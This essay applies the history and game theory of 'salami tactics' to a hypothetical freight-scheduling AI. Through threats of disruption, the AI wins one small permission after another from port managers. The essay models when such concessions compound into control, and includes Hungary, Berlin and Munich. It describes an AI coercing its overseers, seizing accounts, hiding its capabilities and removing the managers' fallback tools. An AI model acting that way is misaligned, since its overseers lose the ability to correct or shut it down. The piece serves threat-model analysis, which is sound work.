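# Salami tactics by an AI: whether small concessions made under threat could add up to control

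## What salami tactics are and how they would apply to an AI

Salami tactics are a way of gaining a great deal through a series of steps, called slices, each too small to provoke serious resistance. The idea comes from party politics and the study of conflict between states. Some of the same reasoning might apply to an AI that can disrupt something people depend on. Such an AI could, in principle, use threats to win small permissions, and each permission might make its next threat harder to refuse.

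Suppose an AI runs freight scheduling for several ports. It assigns ships to berths, cranes to ships, and trucks to slots at the gate. A human dispatcher has to approve any change in the order in which ships unload. The AI tells the port managers that cargo will start to run late unless they let it change the order without that approval. The managers give way because late cargo is expensive and the approval had long been a formality. Some months later the AI threatens delays again and asks for an account that lets it change the settings of the truck-booking system, which also looks like a minor concession.

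This invented case illustrates three terms. Being allowed to reorder ships without the dispatcher is a form of *authority*, which is what an AI may decide without a person's approval. The account is a form of *access*, which is what an AI is technically able to reach or operate, such as accounts, data, computing power and machinery. An AI can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, a scheduler might hold the passwords to every crane and still need a signature to move one. On both occasions, the managers face a *disruption threat*, which is a threat to stop or damage a service or system that people depend on.

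### Where the term comes from

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungary. In the election of November 1945 the Smallholders' Party won 56 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17. Within three years the Communists ran the country. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, later explained the method frankly in an address to a party training course, published in English as *How we took over Hungary* (1952). Before demanding anything, the party estimated how its opponents would react. Where it could, it started with a modest demand, so that its opponents had no reason to unite, and increased the demand later. It first asked for government control of the banks, and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. The state took over industry in four or five phases over several years.

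Rákosi used the word "salami" for only one part of this, the slicing of the Smallholders' Party. In March 1946 the Communists and their allies held mass demonstrations in Budapest to demand that the Smallholders expel their most "reactionary" deputies. The Smallholders expelled 21 of them. (The Orange Files' *The Second Hungarian Republic (1946–1949)* counts 20, and adds that the party hoped to pacify the left.) More expulsions followed anyway, then imprisonments, and in 1947 the Smallholder prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, resigned while in Switzerland rather than return to face a conspiracy charge.

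Besides the expulsions, the Smallholders agreed in the March settlement to let trade unionists onto the committees that were purging the civil service and to accept state supervision of the banks. Rákosi called gains like these "forward positions" that made the Communist Party's further progress easier. So the tactic's originator, or at least its most famous practitioner, already thought that one slice made the next easier to cut.

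He probably did not originate the phrase. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces a dictionary quotation from June 1947, five years before the address, in which people in Budapest were joking that Rákosi had "eaten the last of the salami". Time magazine helped spread the term in English in April 1952, along with a line about cutting "thin slice after thin slice" that is not in the English version of the address.

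The story is also probably tidier than the events were. Rákosi was speaking as a victor to party trainees, and had good reason to present luck as method. The historian Mark Mazower (1998), in an extract titled *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, argues that commentators later imposed the pattern on events that were far more muddled and opportunistic. The Communists also held all of the State Security Authority, the political police, from its first day, rather than gaining it in steps, and refused to share it with their coalition partners. Time also quoted Rákosi as saying that no open armed revolt was possible with Soviet troops in the country. Hungary is therefore poor evidence that small steps are enough by themselves.

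Western strategists adopted the phrase for a different setting. The best-known account is in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling wrote that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades about at the same depth, and a little later he is swimming out of sight.

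The serious point of the joke is that nearly all commitments are vague about small violations. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A promise to resist doesn't apply below some threshold, and usually neither side knows exactly where that threshold is. An opponent can probe below it, call the incident an accident if anyone objects, and otherwise treat it as a precedent.

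Kempton Jenkins, an American diplomat in Berlin from 1958 to 1960, described several examples of salami tactics in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections. East German guards tried to stamp East German visas into Western passports. Accepting a stamp would have been a small concession, but it would have gone some way towards recognising East German sovereignty over the city. East German officers also replaced Soviet ones at checkpoints, and city trains rolled into West Berlin flying East German flags. The Americans on the spot refused to show their passports, but Washington, looking for a compromise, had them hold the passports up to the car window. Time reported a similar sequence while Willy Brandt was mayor of West Berlin. The East German government required passes of West Germans entering East Berlin for five days, then made the requirement permanent the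 following week.

These attempts sometimes failed. When East German guards seized a convoy of six American army trucks on the autobahn, the American commander had tanks load live ammunition and move towards the road, and the Soviets let the trucks go. This is Jenkins's recollection from decades later, and Jenkins had favoured toughness throughout. Schelling thought the Soviet Union made a mistake in Cuba by adding pressure a little at a time without noticing that there was a limit to what the United States would tolerate.

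### Threats, accomplished facts and the failure of talks

These stories involve two different tactics. One is *coercion*, which means getting someone to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening harm. In June 1945, President Truman cut off supplies to the French army until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley in Italy. The other is the *fait accompli*, a change made without the other side's consent, which that side must then accept or run risks to reverse. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine this way in 2014. States still take territory by fait accompli fairly often. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) is about *Taking Territory*, a book by the political scientist Dan Altman. Altman finds that states now tend to seize small regions and then try to avoid war, whereas before 1945 they often started wars to occupy large territories.

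Some scholars would reserve the term for the second kind. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) defines it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. The ports case wouldn't fit that definition, because the AI asks first. Much of what happened in Hungary wouldn't fit either, because the party made demands with a crowd outside. The broader sense, which covers any series of small gains, is older and more useful for discussing AI, since an AI might both ask for concessions and take things without asking.

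The difference still matters because it determines which side must act. If the AI demands a permission, the managers can refuse by doing nothing, and the AI must then decide whether to carry out its threat. If the AI has already taken access to the account, doing nothing lets it keep that access, so the managers must start the confrontation. Maass stresses this reversal, in which the defender has to risk escalating.

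In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. A threat can do the latter only if the victim can avoid the harm by complying, so each threat needs an assurance that the delays won't happen if the victim does what is asked. Schelling considered such assurances especially awkward for threats meant to make someone act rather than hold them back. "Give way" is less clear than "stop where you are" because it doesn't specify how far to go or whether a second demand will follow.

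Schelling also observed that slow pressure tends not to provoke people into fighting back. A landlord who wants a tenant out does better to turn off the water than to remove the furniture by force. A blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so there is no single moment when the target has to respond. Late freight looks like this sort of pressure, but that is an inference from how states and landlords behave. Nobody has observed an AI putting this kind of pressure on a port.

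How much a threat can gain depends on the *disagreement outcome*, which is what each side would get if bargaining failed. In a lawsuit, an example from Powell (1996), a litigant who gives up on settling can go to trial, so what each side expects from the court limits what it will accept beforehand. If bargaining failed between the AI and the ports' managers, the ports might have some weeks of late cargo while people scheduled ships by hand, and the AI might be replaced. The worse the managers think their outcome would be, and the less the AI stands to lose, the more the AI can ask for.

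### Why a fortress differs from a payment

A concession's effect on later bargaining depends on whether it changes the disagreement outcome, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. A *one-off concession* benefits the receiver but leaves later bargaining strength unchanged. If the concession also improves what the receiver can expect should later bargaining fail, it is a *positional concession*.

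Paying money usually doesn't weaken the payer in the next confrontation. A family that pays a ransom makes the kidnapper richer, but its doors are no easier to break down. The kidnapper also learns that the family pays, which affects whether the threat comes back, but that is a separate effect. If a country hands its neighbour a border fortress, however, any later war between them will go worse for the country that gave it up. That country will therefore concede more to avoid a war, and the neighbour can demand more. An administrator's account works like the fortress, because whoever holds it can do more damage, or lock others out, if talks collapse. So does a right of veto, because if the AI can block changes to its own permissions, its managers lose one of their options in a crisis.

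A practical test is to ask whether either side would be in a stronger or weaker position if relations broke down the day after the concession than if they had broken down the day before.

This test has little to do with how large the concession feels, since a permission that looks trivial may shift the balance a lot and a big payment may not shift it at all. That is presumably why positional slices are so attractive to the side demanding them. Whoever must decide whether to resist compares the slice with the harm a fight would do today, and signing an unloading order seems minor by comparison.

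The same type of concession can be one-off or positional. Money becomes positional when it buys capability. A ransom is one-off if it is spent on a car, but positional if it is spent on weapons and recruits. A payment to an AI would be positional if the AI could turn it into computing power or into services that people would find hard to cut off. A concession can also be positional without adding any physical capability. The Berlin visa stamp, for example, would have weakened the Western powers' legal claim to be in the city, and they would have relied partly on that claim in a showdown.

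Political scientists have studied this kind of concession for decades. Fearon (1996) modeled it formally in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, and Powell (2006) gives Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 as an example. Powell connects it to the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once stronger. The port managers might gladly grant one last permission in return for a promise of no more demands. But if that permission is positional, it makes the AI stronger, and the AI may then have no reason to keep its promise.

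### What has to be true of the AI

The theory was developed for states. Applying it to an AI requires several assumptions, which are stipulated to see what would follow from them.

The scenario assumes that the AI wants something people would refuse if it merely asked. The two sides' aims can't conflict completely, though. As Schelling points out, coercion needs some outcome that both sides prefer to the damage, and an AI that wanted freight to be late for its own sake would have no reason to prevent delays in return for a concession. The assumption also excludes a similar process, in which firms routinely give software more permissions because it saves labour. A port could hand over all of its scheduling that way without receiving a threat. That drift may deserve as much worry, but it isn't coercion, and refusing to give in to threats wouldn't prevent it.

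The AI must be able to plan over many steps, or it would have no reason to prefer the account to a more immediately useful favour. Perhaps it needs less foresight than this suggests. Maass notes that salami tactics don't require a full plan made in advance, since an early success may create opportunities that nobody foresaw. An AI could get quite far just by noticing what its last permission had made possible.

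The AI can also cause costly disruption, and can hold back when people comply. How much the disruption would cost depends as much on the ports as on the AI. If the managers could restore last year's scheduling software within an hour, the threat would be nearly empty.

The final assumption is that the AI cannot yet simply take what it wants. Schelling says that a country with enough strength may not need to bargain. Similarly, an AI that could seize every account at once, and keep them, would not need to win small concessions. Together with the assumption about disruption, this limits the question to an AI that is strong enough to cause harm but too weak to take what it wants. It is unclear how wide that range is or how long an AI would stay in it.

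One important difference from a rivalry between states is that the ports own or rent the AI. They may be able to retrain it, replace it, or call in a government far stronger than either party. Maass's version of salami tactics also assumes an enduring rivalry in which both sides watch for shifts in the balance of power, but port managers may not realise they are in one. It isn't obvious whether owning or renting the AI helps the ports more than their inattention hurts them.

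Does each gain really make the next one larger, or do the gains shrink until the process stalls? Why would people yield, especially those who can see where the concessions are leading? Can an AI use the same threat again after the ports have given in once and had time to prepare? If the process does get going, what stops it?

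## How each gain changes the next bargain

Whether each gain makes the next one larger depends on how fast a side's strength in a fight rises with what it already holds. If strength rises slowly, the gains shrink, and the process usually stops while both sides still have something. If strength rises quickly, the gains grow until one side has everything, and a small difference at the start can decide which side that is.

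Fearon's 1996 paper on bargaining over power models this as a game between two imaginary states. It shows how a defender can be right to give way at every step and still end up with nothing. The paper contains no data, so it is not evidence of how governments behave, let alone how an AI would.

### To yield or to fight

Two states divide a territory of size 1. The proposer holds a share x, and the defender holds the rest. In each period the proposer announces a new division, and the defender either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole territory permanently, and the loser drops out. The proposer wins with probability p(x), which rises from 0 when x = 0 to 1 when x = 1. A war reduces the proposer's payoff by c₁ and the defender's by c₂, only in the period when it is fought.

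The odds in a war depend on the share the proposer held before its latest demand. Fearon pictures the demand as a land grab, and if the defender fights back at once, the proposer has had no time to turn the new land into military strength. If the defender accepts the grab, the proposer enters the next period stronger. Each slice accepted therefore leaves the defender with a worse outcome if bargaining later fails, which makes the land a positional concession.

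Both sides put the same weight, δ, on the future, so a benefit one period away counts for δ times as much as the same benefit now. If δ = 0.9, holding the whole territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, it is worth 1/(1 − δ).

The defender compares two things. If it fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p(x), so fighting is worth (1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c₂. Suppose instead that it accepts a demand that raises the proposer's share from x to y. It then enjoys 1 − y for one period and faces the same choice again with odds of p(y). It can still fight at that point, and the proposer, knowing this, will never leave it with more than that fight would be worth. The proposer's best demand is the y that makes the two options equal:

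(1 − p(x)) / (1 − δ) − c₂ = (1 − y) + δ × [(1 − p(y)) / (1 − δ) − c₂]

If the demand is y, the defender does equally well by fighting today or by conceding, keeping what is left for one period, and fighting tomorrow from a weaker position. It accepts any demand up to y and fights over anything larger.

Fearon proves that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. He assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, that the sides can divide the territory as finely as they please, and that p(x) has no sudden jumps. Under those assumptions no war occurs, and the proposer prefers this because a war would destroy some of what it could otherwise collect. But large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, as Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem*.

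### The same fight, with and without consequences

Let c₂ = 1 and δ = 0.9, and let the proposer start with a share of 0.4. The defender's cost of fighting then equals what it would gain from holding the entire territory for one period.

Suppose first that the proposer's chance of winning a fight stays at 0.4 however much land it holds. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the defender, and so is keeping half the territory forever. So the proposer asks for 0.5 and gets it. The defender would refuse any further demand, because its prospects in a fight haven't changed. The defender's loss is real but limited, since this one-off concession raises the proposer's share by only c₂(1 − δ), which is 0.1 here.

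Now let the odds equal the share, so that p(x) = x. A fight is still worth 5 to the defender at the outset, but the defender would now reject a demand for 0.5, because accepting it would bring 0.5 now and 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 1) = 3.6 afterwards, a total of 4.1. The most it will accept is 0.41, which brings 0.59 now and 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.41 afterwards, a total of 5. In the next period, starting from 0.41, the same calculation shows that the most it will accept is 0.42.

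The slice is c₂(1 − δ)², or 0.01, in every period, and after 60 periods the defender has nothing. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, a review of formal models, derive the same formula. (Strictly, the end should come about nine periods sooner. Once the proposer holds 0.9, a fight is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the defender, who has no reason to hold out for the last tenth. Fearon makes the general point that a weak enough state would rather go out of business quietly than fight.)

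So the defender who knows that land brings power concedes a tenth as much in the first period. The proposer takes ten periods to reach the 0.5 that it got at once in the other case, and it keeps gaining after that.

In this second case, the concessions don't compound. Each one makes possible another of the same size, until everything has been lost.

### How steeply strength rises

Fearon makes the slices grow or shrink by letting a side's chance of winning a war rise faster or slower than its share of the territory. The simplest version is a straight line, p(x) = ½ + b(x − ½), cut off at 0 and 1, where x is the side's share and p(x) is its chance of winning. Equal shares give equal chances, and the slope b measures how much a little extra territory raises the chance of winning. The case just worked through has b = 1. Scholars of war call a slope above 1 "offence dominance" and a slope below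 1 "defence dominance", though Fearon warns that they have also used these labels for several other things.

Unless the slope b is 1, there is one share, ½ + c₂(1 − δ)/(1 − b), at which the defender would be equally well off fighting or keeping what it has forever. The slope also determines what happens around that share.

With b = 1.5, the tipping point is at 0.3. Starting from 0.4, the proposer gets a first slice of only about 0.003, but each slice is about 3.4 per cent larger than the last, so the slices double in size roughly every 20 periods. After about 50 periods, the proposer holds so much that it would be certain to win a fight, and it can then take whatever remains.

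With a share below 0.3, the proposer loses land instead of gaining it, even though it names the terms. A proposer with a share of 0.2 would win a fight only one time in twenty. The defender's share of 0.8 is worth 8 if it keeps it for ever, but a fight is worth 8.5 to it. To prevent the fight, the proposer has to hand over land, which makes it weaker, so it has to hand over more. Within about ten periods its share falls to 0.1. It stays there because the defender would lose exactly as much by fighting for the last tenth as that tenth is worth.

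With b = 0.5, the proposer's share drifts towards the critical share of 0.7 from either side and settles there, so a proposer that started with 0.8 would slowly give some back. This happens because the defender's odds of winning a fight fall more slowly than its holdings. When the proposer holds 0.7 of the territory, the defender has only 0.3 left but would still win a fight four times in ten, which is enough to make its refusal believable again.

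| How the odds depend on the share | First slice from 0.4 | Later slices | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.100 | none | 0.5 |
| Weakly (b = 0.5) | 0.027 | each about 9% smaller | 0.7 |
| In proportion (b = 1) | 0.010 | all the same size | 1 |
| Steeply (b = 1.5) | 0.003 | each about 3.4% larger | 1 |

The first concession is smallest in the steep case, where each slice carries the most strength, because a defender who can see this is most reluctant to give one up. Judging the danger by the size of the first concession would therefore rank the cases backwards. The trend over several concessions is a better guide.

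Gains compound, then, only when strength rises more than in proportion to holdings. When the slope is below 1, the slices shrink, but they may not shrink fast enough to leave the defender with anything. Fearon's condition for every starting share to lead to the same resting point is b < 1 − 2c₂(1 − δ), or b < 0.8 in the example. With a slope of 0.9, the proposer takes everything in ever thinner slices. The cost of fighting matters as much as the slope. If c₂ doubles to 2, the resting point for b = 0.5 moves from 0.7 to 0.9, and at 2.5 there is no resting point.

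To test how much of this depends on letting one side make every offer, Fearon allows any bargaining procedure in which either side can choose to fight in any period. In the proportional case, the decline to zero comes entirely from the proposer's right to make take-it-or-leave-it demands. Other procedures could produce almost any path, including no change.

The other two cases hold up better. The results below assume that c₁ is also 1 and cover only peaceful sequences in which the share keeps moving in the same direction. With the steep slope, every such sequence that reaches a share between 0.7 and 0.9 ends with the proposer holding everything or nearly everything. For shares between 0.3 and 0.7, the outcome depends on the procedure. With the gentle slope, nearly every such sequence ends with a share between 0.3 and 0.7.

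The flexibility of these explanations is also a weakness, since, as Baliga and Sjöström remark, a suitable choice of p(x) can account for either peace or war. They also cite work by Beviá and Corchón on an opposite effect, in which a side that has received a transfer may become less aggressive because it has more to lose in a fight and less left to win. Which effect is stronger depends on the case.

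### Why patience slows the slicing without stopping it

One might think this only happens to short-sighted defenders, because a defender who cared enough about the future would see where the concessions were leading and refuse the first one.

The defender in the model knows the whole sequence of slices in advance. The more it cares about the future, the less it yields each time. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in the proportional case, the slice falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and by the formula the territory lasts 6,000 periods instead of 60. If δ falls to 0.8, the slice is 0.04. Part of this effect comes from the assumption that a war harms the defender only once, so the harm matters less to a defender who gives the future more weight. But Fearon shows that slices shrink with patience even if the damage from a war is permanent.

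The defender still yields because refusing would mean fighting now, over this slice. However much the defender values the future, some slice is small enough that giving it up would do the defender less harm than fighting, counting all the consequences. The proposer looks for that slice. The defender would like to commit credibly to fighting over any slice, but when the moment came it would be better off yielding, and the proposer knows that.

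This argument fails if slices have a minimum size. If the smallest piece anyone can transfer in the proportional case is 0.05, accepting 0.45 is worth about 4.6 to the defender and fighting is worth 5, so it would fight. The proposer doesn't want a fight either, so the share stays at 0.4 indefinitely. In general, Fearon finds that when the pieces have a fixed size and the sides are patient enough, the status quo either persists or ends in war, depending on whether one side already prefers fighting to keeping its present share.

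A period in this model includes the time it takes to turn a gain into strength, so it can be much shorter for an AI that could exploit a new password within the hour than for a state that needs years to fortify a province. In the proportional case, shorter periods alone would not let the AI strip the defender much faster. Halving the length of a period doubles c₂ relative to the value of a period and roughly halves 1 − δ, so each slice is about half as large and comes twice as often.

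### Putting an AI into the model

In the ports example, the AI is the proposer and the managers are the defender. The share x is how much of the port's operation the AI controls, counting both access and authority. "Fighting" means cutting the AI off and bearing the disruption. The managers' losses from fighting, c₂, are the late cargo and the weeks of scheduling by hand. δ is the weight the managers give to the port's later years, and p(x) is the chance that the attempt to cut the AI off fails and leaves it in control.

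Nobody has estimated any of these for a real system, and p(x) is especially hard to picture. For a scheduler that the ports rent from a supplier, p(x) may be close to zero at every share the AI could plausibly reach. Each new permission would then do little to strengthen the AI's next threat. Whether particular kinds of access would make the curve steep is a separate, more technical question.

The outcome depends heavily on the managers' own cost of a fight, c₂. In the steep example, cutting c₂ from 1 to 0.5 moves the tipping point from 0.3 to 0.4, which is exactly where the AI starts. The AI then gains nothing, and with any further cut it would lose ground. So a port that could schedule by hand at half the cost might face no slicing at all, rather than slicing at half the speed. This example uses one invented curve, but any curve with a tipping point will have a similar effect.

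The AI's cost of fighting, c₁, doesn't appear in the formula for the slice because the managers decide whether a fight happens, as they would after a fait accompli. When the AI makes a threat instead, the AI makes that decision.

Baliga and Sjöström have a simpler model of that situation, in which a rich country offers a payment and a poor one either accepts it or goes to war. The payment depends on what a war would cost the poor country, not on what it would cost the rich one. The poor country can therefore extort more by appearing to have little to lose from a war. An AI making demands would have the same incentive.

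In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these models to AI. He treats an off-switch as the kind of object Fearon studied, because agreeing to have one would weaken the AI. He puts an AI's right to improve itself in the same category. Goldstein expects compromise over such things to be unusually difficult, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

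Fearon's result suggests that this conclusion is too hasty when power can shift in small steps. There is then always some compromise that both sides prefer to fighting, but it lasts for only one period. Goldstein cites Fearon for the point that rational parties may be able to bargain peacefully through continuous shifts in power, and counts this in favour of peace. It is less comforting for anyone worried about salami tactics, because peace in this model consists of repeated small concessions.

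In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), the AI is instead the side that decides whether to fight. At each step there is some probability that people shut it down, and it can prevent this by irreversibly seizing control at a cost C. This model fits an AI strong enough to take everything at once, and the AI in the ports is not that strong.

### Where the translation strains

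When one state gains land, the other loses it, but an AI's gain in control over a port can also benefit the port's managers. If the AI reorders ships without asking the dispatcher, the ships may well unload faster, and the managers may be better off on every day without a confrontation. In the model's terms, they lose less than the AI gains, so they should be willing to yield more each time. Each concession can still shift the odds in a fight as much as it would if their loss equaled the AI's gain.

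Fearon's defender can also resist only by risking everything, but the managers can cancel one password. The all-or-nothing stakes aren't essential, since Fearon reports very similar results from a version in which a fight merely redraws the boundary and bargaining then resumes. It seems to matter more whether the defender loses less by reversing a smaller concession. In the model, a small concession is safe from challenge because reversing it means a full-sized fight. It would be much less safe if the managers could reverse it by spending an afternoon changing permissions. But if the AI would respond to the lost password by stopping the cranes, the managers would lose as much by reversing a small concession as a large one, and the model would apply again.

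Fearon's model also has only two states, and he admits to taking some liberty in drawing conclusions from it about a world with many. "The managers" might be several port companies, a software supplier, the shipping lines and a government, and it isn't clear that having more parties helps.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a formal model of bargaining between people and AI. In the model, if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with no more than it would get without a deal, however great the AI's need. Applied loosely to the ports, this result suggests that an AI that could work equally well with any of them would have little reason to offer any one of them good terms. A group that alone controlled something the AI needed, such as its computing power, would keep its leverage, though Mohseni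 points out that this leverage may not help anyone else.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives a reason why extra parties could strengthen resistance instead. In a stylised game with three states, a state that buys off one neighbour with resources becomes weaker against the other, so it may prefer to fight even though all three know each other's strength. Similarly, a port that expected shipping lines to exploit its loss of control might refuse a demand from the AI that it would otherwise have met. The game leaves out alliances, however, and an alliance would be an obvious option for the ports.

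Chadefaux also drops the assumption that both sides weigh the future equally. Peaceful slicing can then fail when strength rises steeply enough, most easily if the declining side cares more about the future than the rising side does. It is unclear whether an AI or a port manager with annual targets would care more about the future.

Both sides in Fearon's game know exactly how likely each is to win a fight and how much damage it would do, so the proposer can demand the most the other side will accept without fighting. Goldstein argues that people and AIs would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides have no past fights to learn from, and each has reasons to bluff. An AI might therefore ask for too much by mistake and get cut off, or ask for less than it could have gotten.

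Mohseni adds a reason why the managers might be the side that lacks information. If people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised it, such an AI has a motive to hide what it can do, even if its aims are good. In the model, all highly capable AIs hide their abilities if hiding is easy enough and such AIs aren't too common.

The largest gap between Fearon's game and the AI case is that an AI's odds of winning may improve without any concession. In the game, the odds change only when holdings change, so a defender who gives up nothing gets no weaker. Port managers who refuse every demand might still face a stronger AI next year. Goldstein lists several ways an AI could grow stronger, including more data and computing power, abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, and AI systems that improve AI systems.

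Fearon's equation can be extended to cover an AI that also grows stronger regardless of what the managers do. In the proportional case, suppose this growth adds 0.01 to the AI's chance of winning every period. The first slice then falls from 0.01 to 0.001, because managers who expect to be weaker later have more reason to fight now, and the AI has to demand less at first. The second slice is 0.002, the third is 0.003, and from the eleventh onwards each is larger than it would have been without the growth. If the AI's chance of winning rose by more than about 0.011 a period, it would have to begin by giving things back. So slices might grow even where the concessions themselves don't compound, and an AI that demands little might just be at an early stage of this process.

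Growth of this kind can also lead to a fight. In a two-period game, Chadefaux shows that if the shift in power is large enough, the declining side will fight whatever the other side offers. For this to happen, the rising side's chance of winning has to more than double between the two periods. Mohseni gives people the less violent option of halting the transition to a more capable AI and keeping today's terms. They take it whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off than they are now. Halting may leave both sides worse off, a loss the AI would avoid if it could bind itself to future terms.

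Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will need people less, but treats capability and dependence as separate quantities. Capability alone cancels out of the condition for a deal that benefits both sides, because it multiplies what the AI gets from cooperating and what it could get alone by the same factor. A scheduler that became twice as good at its work, but still needed crews to repair the cranes, would depend on the port as much as before. However, any fixed penalty the port could impose would be half as large relative to the scheduler's payoffs.

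## Concessions that give up the means of resisting: Munich, 1938

A long series of small, peaceful concessions is possible only if the odds of winning a fight change gradually. If a single concession would make the receiver much stronger at once, the defender may prefer to fight rather than concede anything. In September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Czechoslovakia should hand its fortified border to Germany, and nobody fought, which at first sight contradicts the theory.

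### When the odds jump

Fearon says the odds could jump at a river, a mountain range, a line of border fortifications, or "strategic" land such as the Golan Heights between Israel and Syria. Whoever crosses that point gains far more military strength than the extra land would normally bring.

Suppose, as before, that holding the whole territory for ever is worth 10, that a war costs each side 1, and that a benefit one period away is worth 0.9 times as much. The proposer holds 0.4 of the territory but has the better army, and would win a war six times in ten. War is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it, while keeping 0.4 for ever is worth 4, so it will fight unless it gets more land. The next strip of land, however thin, contains the defender's forts, and with those the proposer would win nine times in ten.

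Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the defender. If the defender gives up the strip instead, it keeps at most 0.6 of the territory for one period. After that, it would get 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 from fighting, so the proposer can demand everything that is left. Yielding is worth at most 0.6, so the defender fights.

Both sides would be better off if the proposer took 0.55 of the territory and stopped there for good. The proposer would have 5.5 instead of 5, and the defender would have 4.5 instead of 3. But the commitment problem is especially severe here, because once the proposer had the forts it could take the rest without a war, so its promise to stop would not be credible.

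The jump leads to war only because the proposer would rather fight than keep what it has. If the proposer preferred the status quo, the defender could refuse to hand over the forts and there would be no war. Fearon finds that this kind of war can break out only when power is moderately out of balance, if the two states are equally good at turning land into military strength.

A state may attack a rival because the rival is growing, because whoever strikes first has an advantage, or because the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength, as the forts are. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that bargaining can fail for the same reason in all three cases: power is about to shift by more than peace would save. In the example, peace saves the two sides 2 in total. The forts raise what the proposer can get by fighting from 5 to 8, and that 8 is worth 7.2 when discounted back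 one period. The gain is therefore 2.2, slightly more than the 2 that peace saves.

Powell also corrects Fearon on how big the jump must be. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause a war if the sides are patient enough, because a one-time loss from war matters little over an endless future. But if war permanently destroys a fraction d of everything, Powell calculates that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure fighting between patient states. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides were fighting over, the jump would have to be at least 25 percentage points. Most rivers and ridges probably don't matter that much, but a country's main line of defence might.

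### How the demands rose

Czechoslovakia had about 3 million German-speaking citizens, many of them in the Sudetenland, along the border with Germany and Austria. In April 1938, six weeks after Germany annexed Austria, the Sudeten German Party demanded autonomy for the region, changes in Czechoslovak foreign policy, and compensation for damages since 1918, but the Czechoslovak government refused. According to German History in Documents and Images, a collection of translated sources, Hitler had instigated the party's agitation, and the German war minister had drawn up invasion plans the year before.

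By September Hitler wanted the land itself. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met him at Berchtesgaden on 15 September and agreed in principle, according to Encyc's *Text of the Munich Agreement and British-German Declaration*. Britain and France then proposed to give Germany every area where more than half the people were Sudeten Germans. They did not consult the Czechoslovak government, which refused at first and gave in on 21 September, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Munich Agreement*. The next day, at Godesberg, Hitler told Chamberlain that this was not enough and that the German army must occupy the area within days. The British cabinet and the Czechoslovaks rejected this demand.

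The demand had grown from autonomy to territory to immediate occupation in five months. The last increase came a day after the Czechoslovak government accepted the previous demand. Czechoslovakia mobilised on 23 September. Within five days it had more than a million troops under arms, according to The Smart Set's *Before It's Too Late*, an interview with the historian P. E. Caquet.

The leaders of Germany, Italy, Britain and France met in Munich on 29 September, without Czechoslovakia. Their agreement (Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Munich Agreement*, 1938) gave Hitler most of what he had asked for at Godesberg, but on a slightly slower timetable, with German troops moving in by stages between 1 and 10 October. The second clause required Czechoslovakia to leave "without any existing installations having been destroyed", and held its government responsible for any damage. That wording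 covers forts, although the clause does not mention them.

In *Munich Agreement*, a Radio Prague interview, McEnchroe says that losing this ring of forts and part of its industry left Czechoslovakia defenceless against a future German invasion. The military historian Williamson Murray (2014) considers the country's strategic position in 1938 close to hopeless, but says its surrounding mountains made it much easier to defend than Poland.

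The four powers chose the land to be transferred by the language of its inhabitants, not its military value, but the forts stood on that land and went with it. Granting a request can therefore sharply increase the power of whoever made it, even if the request seems to have nothing to do with power. In the ports case, the AI might ask to delete unused software, which could include the old program the managers would need if they ever had to schedule ships without the AI.

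In return, Hitler renounced any claim to the rest of the country. Britain and France offered to guarantee the new borders, and Germany and Italy promised to do the same once the claims of the Polish and Hungarian minorities were settled. Outside guarantors could in principle solve a commitment problem by punishing a broken promise. But the concession had made this guarantee harder to honour, because Czechoslovakia could no longer hold out for long. German troops occupied the Czech lands in March 1939 and Slovakia became a puppet state, but neither Britain nor France went to war over it.

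### What Germany gained, and when

Accounts of Munich often combine what Germany gained in the autumn of 1938 with what it took the following March. In the autumn, Germany gained the Sudetenland, the forts and part of Czechoslovak industry. Czechoslovakia also had to provide 14.5 tonnes of gold to back the currency circulating in the districts it had lost.

Germany got nearly all the weapons in March 1939. An article on HistoryNet lists 1,502 aircraft, 469 tanks, 500 anti-aircraft guns, 43,000 machine guns, a million rifles, three million artillery shells and a billion rifle rounds. These could in theory equip 30 divisions, but Germany sold much of the stock abroad. The article quotes an estimate from Murray's 1984 book that about ten divisions got some or all of their arms from it. Murray adds that three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France in May 1940 had Czech tanks.

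The March occupation also gave Germany the Škoda Works, one of two large arms complexes. HistoryNet puts Germany's share of world industrial production at 15 per cent after it absorbed Czech industry, but that figure includes Austria, so it doesn't measure what Czechoslovakia alone contributed.

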